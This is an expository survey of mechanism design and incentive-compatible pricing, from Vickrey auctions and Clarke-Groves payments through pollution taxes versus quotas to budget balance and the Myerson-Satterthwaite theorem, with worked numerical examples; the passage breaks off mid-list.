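Vickrey considered a market with so few traders that each can move the price. Sellers hold back supply to raise it and buyers hold back purchases to lower it, so they trade less than they should. An agency that handled all sales could set the price at the competitive level, but it would have to work out that level from the traders' reports, and traders would understate their supply or demand to shift the price in their favour.

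In his scheme, each trader reports how much it would sell or buy at every price. The agency finds the price at which total supply equals total demand, and each trader sells or buys the amount it reported for that price. For each unit, the agency pays the seller the price that would have cleared the market if the seller had sold no more after that unit, rather than paying the clearing price for every unit.

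Suppose many small buyers would together buy 12 − p units at a price of p. Each of two sellers has a marginal cost of q when it produces q units. The market clears at a price of 4, with each seller supplying 4 units. If seller 1 stopped at r units, the market would clear at a price of 6 − r/2. The agency therefore pays seller 1 almost 6 per unit at first and 4 for the last unit, for a total of 20. At a uniform price of 4, seller 1 would receive 16.

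Seller 1 gains from supplying another unit as long as that unit brings in more than it costs, so it stops where 6 − q/2 = q, at the efficient 4 units. In an ordinary market it would supply only 3, because selling more would lower the price of all its units. Under the scheme, the rate for each unit depends only on the buyers' demand and seller 2's supply, so seller 1's report affects how much it sells but not the rates. Each rate is also an externality payment, because it equals what one more unit from seller 1 is worth to everyone else.

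The agency pays the two sellers 40 and collects only 32 from the buyers. Vickrey foresaw this deficit and thought it the scheme's basic drawback, because raising public money is costly. The scheme also rewards size, since the agency would have to pay the two sellers 64 for the same 8 units if they merged. He doubted that anyone could ever justify using the scheme in full. It seemed to him that any way of reducing the cost would either require outside information about the right price or give traders a reason to lie again.

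### The second-price auction

Vickrey was more hopeful about the sale of a single item. He proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value a dominant strategy. If three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 5, the winner pays 8. This is the harm the winner does to the others, since without the winner the second bidder would have received an item worth 8 and the third would still have received nothing. There is no deficit because only the buyers report values, and the seller accepts whatever price results.

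In the more common sealed-bid sale, the winner pays its own bid, so each bidder bids less than its value and has to guess how much less. Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for N bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bids (N − 1)/N of its value, or half if there are two bidders. The bidder with the highest value still wins, and the seller earns the same on average as in a second-price auction. But if bidders expect some rivals to have higher values than others, they lower their bids by different amounts, and the item can go to someone who values it less. The second-price rule avoids this, and bidders don't need to study each other.

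The rule requires bidders to trust the seller, who could submit a false bid just below the highest one. Vickrey suggested having a trustworthy third party collect the bids and showing the winner the bid that set the price.

### Clarke's charge for public goods

A public good, such as street lighting, serves everyone. If residents pay in proportion to what they say it is worth, each has a reason to understate its value and let the others pay. If the government fixes their shares in advance, the residents disagree about how much to buy. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, combined fixed shares with a charge for changing the quantity.

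Suppose lighting costs 12 per unit and the centre assigns residents A and B a price of 6 each. Each resident then reports what one more unit would be worth to them at each quantity q. A reports 10 − q and B reports 12 − q. The centre provides 5 units, because at that quantity A's value of 5 and B's value of 7 add up to the unit cost of 12.

To calculate A's bill, the centre first works out how much it would have provided if A had reported nothing and accepted the price of 6. That quantity is 6 units, because B's marginal value at the sixth unit is 6. A therefore owes a fixed charge of 6 × 6 = 36. A's report cut the quantity from 6 to 5, which saved 12 in costs but deprived B of lighting worth 6.5. The centre deducts the difference of 5.5 from A's charge, leaving a bill of 30.5. B's report raised the quantity from 4 to 5, and B's bill is also 30.5.

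If A understated its value as 8 − q, the centre would provide 4 units. A's bill would fall by 4.5, but A would lose lighting worth 5.5. Overstating its value would raise A's bill by more than the extra lighting was worth.

The residents pay 61 for lighting that costs 60. Clarke showed that contributions always at least cover the cost, and estimated that the excess becomes tiny as the group grows. But in a large group, a single report has little effect on the outcome, so people have little reason to work out what the good is worth to them. Clarke expected many to accept their assigned price without reporting anything, while those with unusual tastes might report through groups.

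### The general payment and why truth is best

In Groves's model of a firm, division managers exchange messages with the head and then make some decisions themselves. Groves proved that when the firm pays each division according to the others' expected profits, it is a Nash equilibrium for all the managers to send accurate messages and make good decisions. If the head instead makes the whole decision after a single round of reports, the same kind of payment makes honest reporting a dominant strategy.

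Let vᵢ(d) be the true value of outcome d to agent i, and let v̂ᵢ(d) be the value it reports. The centre chooses the outcome d* with the largest sum of reported values and pays agent i

tᵢ = (the sum of the others' reported values at d*) − hᵢ,

where hᵢ can be any function of the others' reports. A negative tᵢ is a charge. Agent i's payoff is then

vᵢ(d*) + (the sum of the others' reported values at d*) − hᵢ.

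Agent i's report cannot change hᵢ or the others' reports, so it affects the agent's payoff only through the choice of d*. The agent wants the outcome that maximises its own true value plus the others' reported values. If it reports truthfully, the centre maximises that sum, so no other report can give it a higher payoff.

The proof does not assume that the others are honest. If they lie, the outcome may be bad for the group, but agent i still cannot gain by lying. If everyone tells the truth, the outcome is best for the group. The centre does not need to know any values in advance, but each agent must know what every outcome is worth to it.

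A dominant strategy does not rule out other equilibria. Suppose two bidders in a Vickrey auction value an item at 10 and 8, but the first bids nothing and the second bids 20. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though the bidder who values the item less wins it. Bidding 20 is risky for the second bidder, because if the first bid 10, the second would pay 10 for an item it values at 8.

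A Clarke payment results from setting hᵢ equal to the largest total value that the others could have had if the centre had ignored agent i's values. The agent then pays

(the others' reported value at the outcome best for them) − (their reported value at d*).

The Clarke payment is never negative, since no outcome gives the others more than the one that is best for them. It is zero unless agent i's report changes the outcome. In the lighting example, each resident pays 30 as its share of the cost and a Clarke payment of 0.5. The winner's price in a second-price auction is also a Clarke payment. To calculate all the payments, the centre has to find the best outcome for the whole group, then again with each agent left out in turn, which means solving 101 problems for 100 agents.

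### Why other payments do not work

In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977), Laffont and Green proved that any mechanism with dominant strategies and Pareto optimal outcomes belongs to the class that Groves proposed. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. With quasilinear utility, the centre must therefore choose the outcome with the largest total value.

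An auction shows why the payments can vary so little. Suppose the highest rival bid is 8. If winning costs a bidder 7 more than losing, a bidder that values the item at 7.5 will exaggerate to win, although the rival values it more. If winning costs 9 more than losing, a bidder that values the item at 8.5 will let it go, although it should win. Only a difference of 8 gives the right result for every possible value. The centre can still use hᵢ to add an amount that the bidder pays whether it wins or loses.

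The argument requires that the bidder's value can be close to 8, both above and below it. If the value can only be 5 or 10, the bidder will still tell the truth when winning costs 6 or 9 more than losing. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that Groves's payments are the only ones that work if the set of possible value functions is smoothly connected. Roughly, this means that a smooth path within the set joins any two of its value functions. Convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members, meet this condition. Holmstrom also gave an example in which the set is not smoothly connected and other payments work.

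These theorems mean that when the centre wants both efficiency and dominant strategies, it can usually respond to a deficit or an unpopular charge only by choosing a different hᵢ.

### The two users again

In the shared service, each user's benefit from x units is 20x − x²/2, and the centre assigns 4 units to each user when both report truthfully. Each user is left with 13.33 after the Clarke payment of 26.67, compared with 24 after the Pigouvian tax of 16. The Clarke payment is larger because it also counts what the other user would gain by using more units if the payer were absent.

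A user does not gain by lying about its benefit function. If user 1 reports the 20 in its function as 15, the centre assigns 1 unit to user 1 and 6 units to user 2. User 1's Clarke payment falls to 6.67, but its payoff after the payment also falls, to 5.83. If it reports 25, it gets 7 units and pays 46.67, and its payoff is again 5.83.

One might expect the higher payment to make user 1 take less than 4 units. It does not, because user 1's report also changes how much the centre gives user 2. Near the optimum, a report that gets user 1 one more unit costs user 2 two-thirds of a unit. The effects on user 1 are as follows:

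| Effect of one more unit for user 1, near the optimum | Pigouvian tax | Clarke payment |
|---|---|---|
| Change in user 2's use | 0 | −0.67 |
| Increase in user 1's payment to the centre | 4 | 6.67 |
| Saving to user 1 because user 2 uses less | 0 | 2.67 |
| Net cost to user 1 of the correction | 4 | 4 |

User 1 therefore has the same incentive at the margin under both schemes, although the Clarke payment takes more money from it.

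### Paying for a report or for an action

In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (2005), Sandholm explains how two schemes can both charge agents for their externalities but charge different amounts. In a VCG mechanism, an agent chooses a report, so it pays for how that report changes the outcome the centre selects, whereas under a price scheme it chooses an action, so it pays for that action's direct effect on others. Sandholm's own price scheme is a current-impact charge, or a subsidy when the effect is positive.

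The difference can turn a payment into a charge. In Sandholm's example, consumers choose between technical standards, and each benefits when more people use the same one. Suppose each of three consumers gains 2 for every person who uses their chosen standard, including themselves. Consumer 1 gains an extra 5 from standard A, while consumers 2 and 3 each gain an extra 2 from standard B. The total is 23 if all three choose A and 22 if all three choose B. Any other arrangement gives less, so they should all choose A.

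Under the price scheme, each consumer receives 4, because their using A instead of nothing makes A worth 2 more to each of the other two. Under the Clarke mechanism, consumer 1 pays 4, because consumers 2 and 3 would get 16 in total if everyone used B but get only 12 when everyone uses A. Clarke's comparison keeps consumer 1 on the network in both cases, so it leaves out the benefit to the others of consumer 1 joining.

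Sandholm also considers a modified Clarke mechanism, which compares the outcome with the best one for the others if the agent used no standard at all:

| Payment received | Price scheme | Clarke | Modified Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Consumer 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Consumer 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Under the modified mechanism, consumer 1 pays zero because the others gain as much from consumer 1 joining their network as they lose from being moved to the standard they like less.

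The ordinary Clarke mechanism can also charge someone for staying out. Suppose one consumer dislikes the technology so much that it is best for only the other two to use A. The consumer who stays out still pays 4, because joining would have given each of the others 2 more. The price scheme and the modified mechanism charge that consumer nothing.

A VCG mechanism must also ensure that agents do what the centre assigns them. In Sandholm's example, ten identical people choose between two activities, each worth 10 minus the number of people doing it. The best result is five people in each. But if the centre has to treat everyone alike, it cannot give them dominant strategies that produce this result, because people in the same position would have the same incentives. It has to tell particular people which activity to do and punish those who disobey. Sandholm therefore favours VCG mechanisms where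 the centre can easily collect reports and control the outcome. He thinks prices may be better in large groups that interact repeatedly, such as drivers on a highway network.

### When one agent's information affects another's value

The truthfulness proof assumes private values, meaning that each agent's value depends only on its own information. But an oil company's survey may also contain information about what a tract is worth to a rival. An agent's report can then change the centre's estimate of the others' values, and therefore the agent's own payment, which was supposed to be beyond its control.

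Suppose the centre can summarise two bidders' information as single numbers, or signals, s₁ and s₂. The item is worth s₁ + s₂/2 to bidder 1 and s₂ + s₁/2 to bidder 2, so it should go to the bidder with the higher signal. If the signals are 10 and 8, bidder 1 should win, and a charge equal to bidder 2's value would be 8 + 5 = 13. But bidder 1 can lower this charge to about 12, and still win, by reporting a signal just over 8.

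The remedy is to charge bidder 1 what the item would be worth to bidder 2 if bidder 1's signal were just high enough to win. In the example, that signal is 8, so bidder 1 pays 8 + 4 = 12 for any higher report. The item is worth 14 to bidder 1, who therefore gains 2. Honest reporting is now an equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy, because bidder 1 could overpay if bidder 2 exaggerated its signal.

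Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show that payments of this kind can work more generally when each agent has a single signal. They trace the idea to Pigou, since each payment reflects the cumulative effect of an agent's report on the others. Ordering the outcomes by how much the agent's signal raises its own value must give the same order as ordering them by how much the signal raises total value. This fails if, for example, bidder 1's good news about the item raises bidder 2's value more than bidder 1's. Bidder 1 should then win less often as its signal rises, but no payment can make it more willing to give up the item when it values the item more. The centre also has to know how strongly each signal affects everyone's values.

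Jehiel and Moldovanu find that efficiency is usually impossible when each agent has two or more signals. For example, two firms might be choosing between sites A and B for a shared plant. Firm 1 has surveyed both sites and given each a score. Each point for A is worth 1 to each firm, while each point for B is worth 1 to firm 1 only. Firm 2 gets a known value of 2 from B.

| Firm 1's scores for A and B | Firm 1's value, A and B | Total value, A and B | Best site |
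|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 | B |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 5 | A |

Firm 1 values the two sites equally in both cases, so any set of payments gives it the same reason to favour one site over the other, even though the best site changes. The centre could try to make firm 1 indifferent and hope that it tells the truth, but if the scores were 1.1 and 1, firm 1 would push for A although B was still better for the group.

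The general condition is that an agent's signals must have the same relative weights in its own value as in total value. In the example, a point for A and a point for B matter equally to firm 1, but the point for A matters twice as much to the group. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the relative weights match only in special cases, such as private values or signals that affect everyone equally. Their result concerns incentives alone and does not require payments to balance. It assumes that signals are statistically independent across agents. Other economists had found efficient mechanisms for some cases with correlated signals, but those mechanisms may need extremely large payments.

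In 2004, Claudio Mezzetti showed that the centre can often avoid this impossibility by delaying the payments. In his mechanism, the agents report their information and the centre chooses an outcome. After experiencing it, the agents report what it was actually worth to them. The centre then pays each agent the value that the others report in this second round, minus an amount that the agent's own reports cannot change.

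In the site example, firm 1 now receives firm 2's actual value as well as its own. When both scores are 1, it expects 2 from A and 3 from B, so it wants the centre to choose B. When both are 3, it expects 6 from A and 5 from B, so it wants A. Its payoff again matches the group's total, and reporting honestly is best for it as long as firm 2 later reports its value honestly.

Firm 2's report of its actual value affects only firm 1's payment, so at that stage firm 2 has no financial reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and a small bribe from firm 1 could lead it to exaggerate. The mechanism also requires agents to learn what the outcome was worth to them before the centre settles the payments. That may be possible within a year for a shared plant, but a polluter's neighbours may not discover the damage to their health for decades.

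## Regulating polluters whose costs are hidden, 1974 to 2002

A pollution regulator can often measure what each factory emits and estimate the damage, but it rarely knows how much it would cost the factory to emit less. If the regulator asks, the factory's owner has a reason to exaggerate the cost, because a regulator that believes cuts are expensive will demand fewer of them.

Suppose a factory would emit θ tonnes if left alone. Cutting its emissions to x tonnes costs (θ − x)²/2, so the last tonne it cuts costs θ − x. The factory knows θ, but the regulator knows only that θ is equally likely to be 9 or 15. Emissions of x tonnes do damage of x², so the last tonne emitted does 2x of damage. Cost plus damage is lowest where θ − x = 2x, that is, at 3 tonnes if θ is 9 and 5 tonnes if θ is 15.

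### A flat tax or a fixed quota

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared two simple policies that a regulator could set without knowing the factory's costs. The regulator could fix the quantity of emissions, or fix a tax per tonne and let the factory choose the quantity. In the example, the best quota is 4 tonnes and the best tax is 8 per tonne. Emissions under the quota stay the same whatever the factory's costs, while emissions under the tax respond too much to those costs, at 1 tonne if θ is 9 and 7 tonnes if θ is 15.

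Which mistake is worse depends on how fast the harm rises. The table also shows a case where damage is only x²/4, so the last tonne does x/2 of harm. The best quota is then 8 tonnes and the best tax is 4.

| Harm done by the last tonne | Average cost plus damage, if the regulator knew θ | With the best quota | With the best flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 51 | 52.5 | 57 |
| x/2 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 26.25 |

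Weitzman's formula gives the difference between the last two columns. Let c be the slope of marginal cost, meaning how much more each further tonne costs to cut, and let d be the slope of marginal damage. Suppose the factory's marginal cost turns out to be higher than the regulator expected by ε. Under the tax, the factory emits ε/c tonnes more than the quota would have allowed. The first of these extra tonnes saves ε more than the harm it does, and the gap shrinks by c + d with each tonne. The tax therefore beats the quota by

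ε(ε/c) − (c + d)(ε/c)²/2 = ε²(c − d)/(2c²).

If σ² is the average of ε², the average advantage of the tax is

Δ = σ²(c − d)/(2c²).

In the example, c is 1 and σ² is 9, so Δ is −4.5 when d is 2 and 2.25 when d is ½. The tax is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal damage, and the quota is better if marginal damage is steeper. When damage rises steeply, a small error in the quantity causes a large loss, and only the quota controls the quantity. Weitzman's extreme case is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights, where offering airlines a price per flight would be a poor way to get exactly that number.

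Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula because, when it is unrelated to costs, it hurts taxes and quotas equally. If cutting pollution tends to be expensive just when pollution is most harmful, that favors quotas, since a tax lets factories pollute more at the worst time. Having many factories with unrelated costs favors taxes, because a single tax rate shifts the cuts to wherever they are cheapest, which tradable quotas can also do but separate quotas cannot.

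Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, applied the rule to carbon dioxide. The damage comes from the total stock in the atmosphere, and five or ten years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to it. Marginal damage therefore barely changes with emissions over that period, which strongly favours a tax. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, note that an innovation that makes cuts cheaper also reduces future emissions, and so the future stock. If a smaller stock makes each tonne emitted today less harmful, low costs coincide with low damage, which strengthens the case for quotas.

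### A tax schedule equal to the harm

Weitzman considered only a single price or a single quantity because they were simple and familiar, and he acknowledged that there was no good reason in principle to stop there. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argued that the case for quotas depended entirely on this restriction. The regulator can instead publish a schedule in which the tax bill for each level of emissions equals the harm done at that level.

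In the example, the factory's bill would be x². The factory would then minimise (θ − x)²/2 + x², the total of cost and damage, and would choose 3 tonnes or 5 depending on its costs. The regulator can set this more flexible tax without knowing θ or even the odds, which it needed to work out the quota of 4 and the flat tax of 8. Kaplow and Shavell thought the tax would not be very difficult to administer, since people already look up their income tax in a table.

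A quota is a tax schedule with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate above it, so it cannot do better than the best schedule. This holds even if the regulator is unsure about the harm. Kaplow and Shavell show that the regulator should then charge the expected harm at each level of emissions, provided that the factory's costs reveal nothing about the harm. They argue that a dictator who knew the factory's costs but was equally unsure about the harm would minimise cost plus expected harm, and this tax makes the factory do the same.

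If every tonne does the same harm, the schedule is just a flat rate, and it works for any number of factories.

### When several factories share the damage

Rising marginal harm creates a problem when there is more than one factory. Suppose two factories emit x₁ and x₂ tonnes, the damage is half the square of the total, and θ is 9 for factory 1 and 15 for factory 2. The last tonne from either factory does harm equal to x₁ + x₂. The best total is 8 tonnes, with 1 from factory 1 and 7 from factory 2. At those levels, the last tonne cut costs 8 at each factory.

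The right marginal rate for factory 1 is x₁ + x₂, so its schedule depends on what factory 2 does. If factory 1 expects factory 2 to emit 5 tonnes, it will emit 2 tonnes instead of 1. Setting each factory's marginal rate equal to its own emissions doesn't solve the problem, because they would then emit 4.5 and 7.5 tonnes, for a total of 12. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, also note that if every firm has the same rising schedule, larger polluters face a higher rate on their last tonne, so the cuts don't happen where they are cheapest.

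### Licences that the regulator buys back

One solution is to ask the firms about their costs before setting the policy. Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, proposed that each firm report how many emission licences it would want at each price. The regulator issues the number of licences at which the reported value of one more licence equals the marginal damage. It also promises to buy back any unused licence for that amount.

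The two factories' true demand at a price of p is 24 − 2p. The next table shows what happens if they buy all their licences in a competitive market, and if their reports overstate or understate this total:

| Reported demand | Licences issued | Buy-back price | Market price | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 too low at every price | 7 | 7 | 8.5 | 7 |
| True | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 too high at every price | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

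Understating demand makes licences scarce, which raises their price. Overstating it raises the buy-back price, and nobody will sell a licence for less than the regulator pays. The market price is therefore lowest when total reported demand is accurate. Since a factory that has to buy its licences wants a low price, it should tell the truth if it expects the others to do so. Two factories' lies could also cancel out, but total emissions would still be right and trading would put the cuts where they were cheapest.

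The argument fails if the regulator gives the licences away. If the two factories reported truthfully, they would spend 64 on cutting emissions. If they exaggerated until the regulator issued 15 licences and offered to buy them back at 15 each, they could stop emitting at a cost of 153 and sell all the licences back for 225. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, proves that when licences are free, firms exaggerate as much as they can in the only equilibrium outcome.

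Montero also explains that auctioning the licences doesn't necessarily help. When all bidders pay the same price, each can gain by understating its demand, like the buyers in Vickrey's market. If firms expect this to keep the auction price low, they again have a reason to exaggerate in their reports, because they can buy licences cheaply and sell them back at the higher price. According to *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control*, the scheme also fails to reward honest reports when citizens buy licences to reduce pollution, though a version with a minimum price does reward them.

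### A tax based on the other firms' reports

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, wanted a scheme that did not need a competitive licence market, or the assumption that a tonne does the same harm whichever firm emits it. They adapted the Groves payment. Firms report their costs, and the regulator works out the emissions plan that would be best if the reports were true. Firm i then chooses its actual emissions, xᵢ, and pays

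Tᵢ = D(xᵢ, the others' planned emissions) + (the others' reported costs under the plan) + Aᵢ.

The first term is the total damage if firm i emits xᵢ and the others keep to the plan. It makes the firm pay for the full harm of its last tonne. Because the formula uses the others' planned emissions rather than their actual emissions, firm i knows its whole tax schedule before it acts.

On its own, this term would give firms a reason to lie. If factory 1 in the example honestly reports its θ of 9, it emits 1 tonne, spends 32 on cuts and pays 32 for damage. If it reports 15, the regulator plans for factory 2 to emit 5 tonnes instead of 7. Factory 1 can then emit 2 tonnes, spending 24.5 on cuts and paying 24.5 for damage, which saves it 15.

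The second term removes this gain by charging factory 1 for the cuts it pushes onto factory 2. The lie would raise factory 2's costs from 32 to 50, which would add 18 to factory 1's tax and leave it 3 worse off. Honesty is a dominant strategy, as under any Groves payment.

The last term, Aᵢ, has the same role as hᵢ in the Groves payment. For example, the regulator could use it to subtract the lowest total of damage and cost possible if firm i emitted nothing. Factory 1 would then pay 7.75 for its 1 tonne, and factory 2 would pay 43.75 for its 7 tonnes, or 6.25 per tonne. The regulator would collect 51.5, although the damage is only 32.

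Dasgupta and colleagues also considered regulators with aims other than minimising the sum of pollution damage and the cost of cutting emissions. Such a regulator can still set taxes that make it better for a firm to report its costs truthfully than to misreport them slightly, if the regulator's aims call for letting firms with higher costs emit more.

Chavez and Stranlund (2009) observe that methods that get firms to reveal their costs have had little influence on environmental policy, and that the taxes these methods produce tend to be nonlinear and to differ between firms. Kennedy and colleagues say regulators rarely use the methods because of this complexity. A regulator would have to explain to factory 1 why it pays more per tonne than a much larger polluter.

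### Taxing expected damage without any reports

Dasgupta and colleagues also designed a tax for a regulator that receives no reports. The regulator must know how likely each level of costs is, and the firms' costs must be independent of each other. The tax formula is the same, except that the regulator averages over the possible values of the other firms' emissions and costs instead of using their plans and reports. The others' expected costs are a fixed sum because firm i sends no report that could change them, so the expected damage is the only part of the tax that affects its choice.

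Suppose θ is equally likely to be 9 or 15 at each of the two factories, independently. Each factory emits 4 tonnes on average, so the other's marginal tax rate is its own emissions plus 4. A factory emits 2.5 tonnes if its θ is 9 and 5.5 if its θ is 15. The rate no longer depends on the other factory's actual costs, which causes some loss:

| Policy for the two factories | Average cost plus damage |
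|---|---|
| Tax based on reports | 99 |
| Tax on expected damage | 100.5 |
| Flat tax of 8 | 105 |
| Quota of 4 tonnes each | 105 |

When there are many firms, the loss becomes a negligible share of total costs. High and low costs then balance out, so the regulator can predict total emissions and the marginal damage quite accurately. With 100 such factories, and marginal damage equal to twice their average emissions, the loss falls from 1.5% of total costs to about 0.1%. A flat tax of 8 does almost as well in this case, because a single factory barely affects the marginal damage.

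The small loss depends on the factories' costs being independent. If a common cause, such as the price of clean fuel, gave all 100 factories the same θ, their costs would not balance out. Under the flat tax, they would all emit 1 tonne when the best amount is 3, or all emit 7 when the best amount is 5. The loss per factory would be 6, as it was for the single factory at the start, instead of 0.06.

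Kennedy and colleagues suggest a simpler way to get some of the benefit of a rising schedule. The regulator charges one rate up to a set level of emissions and a higher rate above it, as many water and electricity companies already do. All firms face the same steps. The best schedule is steeper when costs across the whole industry are less certain, and flatter when firms differ in ways the regulator can observe.

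### Learning the rate over time

Kaplow and Shavell proposed two ways to regulate several firms without asking about their costs. The regulator could add up all the firms' emissions at the end of each period, such as a week, and charge each firm at the marginal damage for that total. Firms would have to guess the rate when deciding how much to emit, but Kaplow and Shavell thought firms would soon guess well, as they do when forecasting the prices of their supplies. Alternatively, the regulator could announce a flat rate in advance and revise it each period based on how firms responded. A regulator that set quotas couldn't learn in this way, because a firm that simply complies with its quota reveals nothing about its costs.

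Kaplow and Shavell expected these revisions to bring the rate close to marginal damage quite soon, but that depends on how far the regulator moves the rate each time. Suppose the 100 factories all have a θ of 15, for which the right tax is 10. At a tax of 8 they emit 7 tonnes each, and marginal damage is 14. If the regulator raises the tax to 14, emissions fall to 1 tonne each and marginal damage falls to 2, so the next revision would set the tax at 2, even further from 10. Moving the tax only halfway to marginal damage each time works better, giving rates of 11, 9.5 and 10.25. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged that large firms might also change their emissions to influence the next rate.

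Their other suggestion avoids revisions by using tradable permits with different usage fees. Each permit's fee equals the harm done by the corresponding tonne, so in the two-factory example the fees rise steadily from 0 as more permits are used. The factories use the permits with the lowest fees first and stop at 8 tonnes, where the fee is 8. A permit with a fee of 3 sells for 5, so the price and fee of any permit used add up to 8, and both factories face the right rate. The regulator needs to know only the damage schedule, but the permit market has to be competitive, and a market with two factories is unlikely to be.

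## Balancing the budget with voluntary participation, 1977 to 2013

In the shared service, Clarke payments take 53.33 from the two users, out of a total welfare of 80. That money isn't wasted if a government or a seller collects it, but two users who run the service themselves have nobody to give it to. Splitting it equally would spoil their incentives, as it did with the earlier charges. The group needs budget balance, meaning that all agents' payments sum to zero, so no money enters or leaves.

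### Why the payments rarely sum to zero

Adding up the Groves payments of n agents counts each agent's value n − 1 times and subtracts every hᵢ. The budget therefore balances only if

(n − 1)W = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ,

where W is the largest total value for the given reports.

With two agents, this becomes W = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ depends only on agent 2's report and h₂ only on agent 1's. A given change in agent 1's report must then change W by the same amount whatever agent 2 reports. Suppose two residents could each value a project at anything between −2 and 2. If resident 2's value is 2, raising resident 1's value from −1 to 1 raises W from 1 to 3. If resident 2's value is −2, the two reject the project either way and W stays at zero, so no h₁ and h₂ can fit both cases.

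Over broad domains, only Groves payments combine efficiency with dominant strategies, so if they cannot balance the budget, no mechanism with both properties can. Baliga and Maskin's *Mechanism Design for the Environment* (2003) credits the impossibility of balance to Green and Laffont's 1979 book *Incentives in Public Decision Making*. Walker's *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (1980) proved that any mechanism that never rewards lying misses the Pareto optimum for almost all preferences, because it either picks the wrong outcome or lets money leave the group. Hurwicz and Walker's *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (1990) extended the result to economies in which people only exchange private goods.

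With three or more agents, the budget can sometimes be balanced exactly. This works if W, the total value of the best decision, is a sum of pieces that each leave out at least one agent's report. The centre can then build hᵢ, the part of agent i's payment that doesn't depend on i's own report, from pieces that leave out that report. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) gives an exact test for smooth value functions, which amounts to differentiating W once with respect to every agent's report and checking that the result is always zero.

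For example, three housemates are choosing how many hours a day, K, to run a free heating system. Each values K hours at θK − K²/2, so θ is that housemate's ideal number of hours. The best K is the average of the three ideals, and W is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)²/6. Multiplied out, this contains products of two ideals but never of all three, so the test gives zero. The centre can set

h₁ = (θ₂² + θ₃² + 4θ₂θ₃)/6

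and use the same formula for the other two. If the ideals are 3, 6 and 9, the heating runs for 6 hours, and the first and third housemates each pay 1.5 to the second. If the first claimed an ideal of 0, the heating would run for 5 hours, which would be worth 2.5 more to that housemate but cost 4 more.

Groves and Martin Loeb had discovered this quadratic exception, and Laffont and Maskin conjectured that it was the only nontrivial one. The exception already fails if each housemate values K hours at K − θK².

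### Paying for the expected effect

Groves payments are hard to balance because each one depends on everyone's reports at once. In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, proposed paying each agent for the expected effect of its report on the others, calculated before the others' reports are known.

Let gᵢ be the total value that the others can expect, given agent i's report, if they report honestly. Agent i receives gᵢ, and the other n − 1 agents fund it in equal shares. Its net payment is

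tᵢ = gᵢ − (the sum of the other agents' g)/(n − 1).

These payments always sum to zero. Agent i's own expected value plus gᵢ equals the expected value of W, and its contributions to the others play the same role as hᵢ. On average, the agent therefore has the same incentive as under a Groves payment.

Balancing the budget this way weakens the guarantee, because honesty is best for an agent only if the others are honest too. Honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which each agent knows its own values and has only beliefs about everyone else's. The centre must know the probabilities of the possible values. If it has them wrong, the payments still sum to zero, but honesty may no longer be best. The agents' values must also be independent, because an agent whose own value reveals something about the others' would expect a different average effect from the one the centre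 calculated. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet thought independence very restrictive, and showed that a weaker condition is enough when each agent has a finite number of possible values.

Suppose two residents each value a project at +2 or −1, with equal chances, and they build it if the sum is positive, which it is unless both values are −1. A resident who reports +2 ensures that the project is built, which is worth 0.5 on average to the other resident, so the first resident earns 0.5. If a resident reports −1, the project is built only when the other values it at +2. This is worth 1 on average to the other, so the resident who reported −1 earns 1. Each resident pays what the other earns. If the reports differ, the resident who reported +2 therefore pays the other a net 0.5, and if they match, the payments cancel.

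Both types do best by telling the truth. A −1 resident expects −0.25 from telling the truth and −1.25 from lying, while a +2 resident expects 1.75 from telling the truth and 1.25 from lying. But the −1 resident would still rather stay out if staying out means there is no project, so the scheme fails voluntary participation, the condition that no agent expects to do worse in the scheme than outside it.

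The table compares this scheme with three others:

| Payments | +2 resident expects | −1 resident expects | Average money left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Clarke | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected externality | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| If reports differ, the +2 resident pays the other 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under Clarke payments, a +2 resident pays 1 for imposing the project on a −1 neighbour, and that money leaves the group. The last scheme meets every condition, though only just, since a +2 resident expects the same from lying as from telling the truth. The residents would be honest even without payments. Honesty is easy to achieve in this example because there are only two possible values, so no resident can misreport by a small amount.

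### A buyer and a seller

When values can lie anywhere in a range, participation becomes a problem for every balanced scheme. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows only their own value, the two values are independent, and each can be anywhere in its own range. If the ranges overlap, no mechanism can do all of the following without an outside subsidy:

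- make honesty an equilibrium
- ensure that neither trader expects to lose by taking part
- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more

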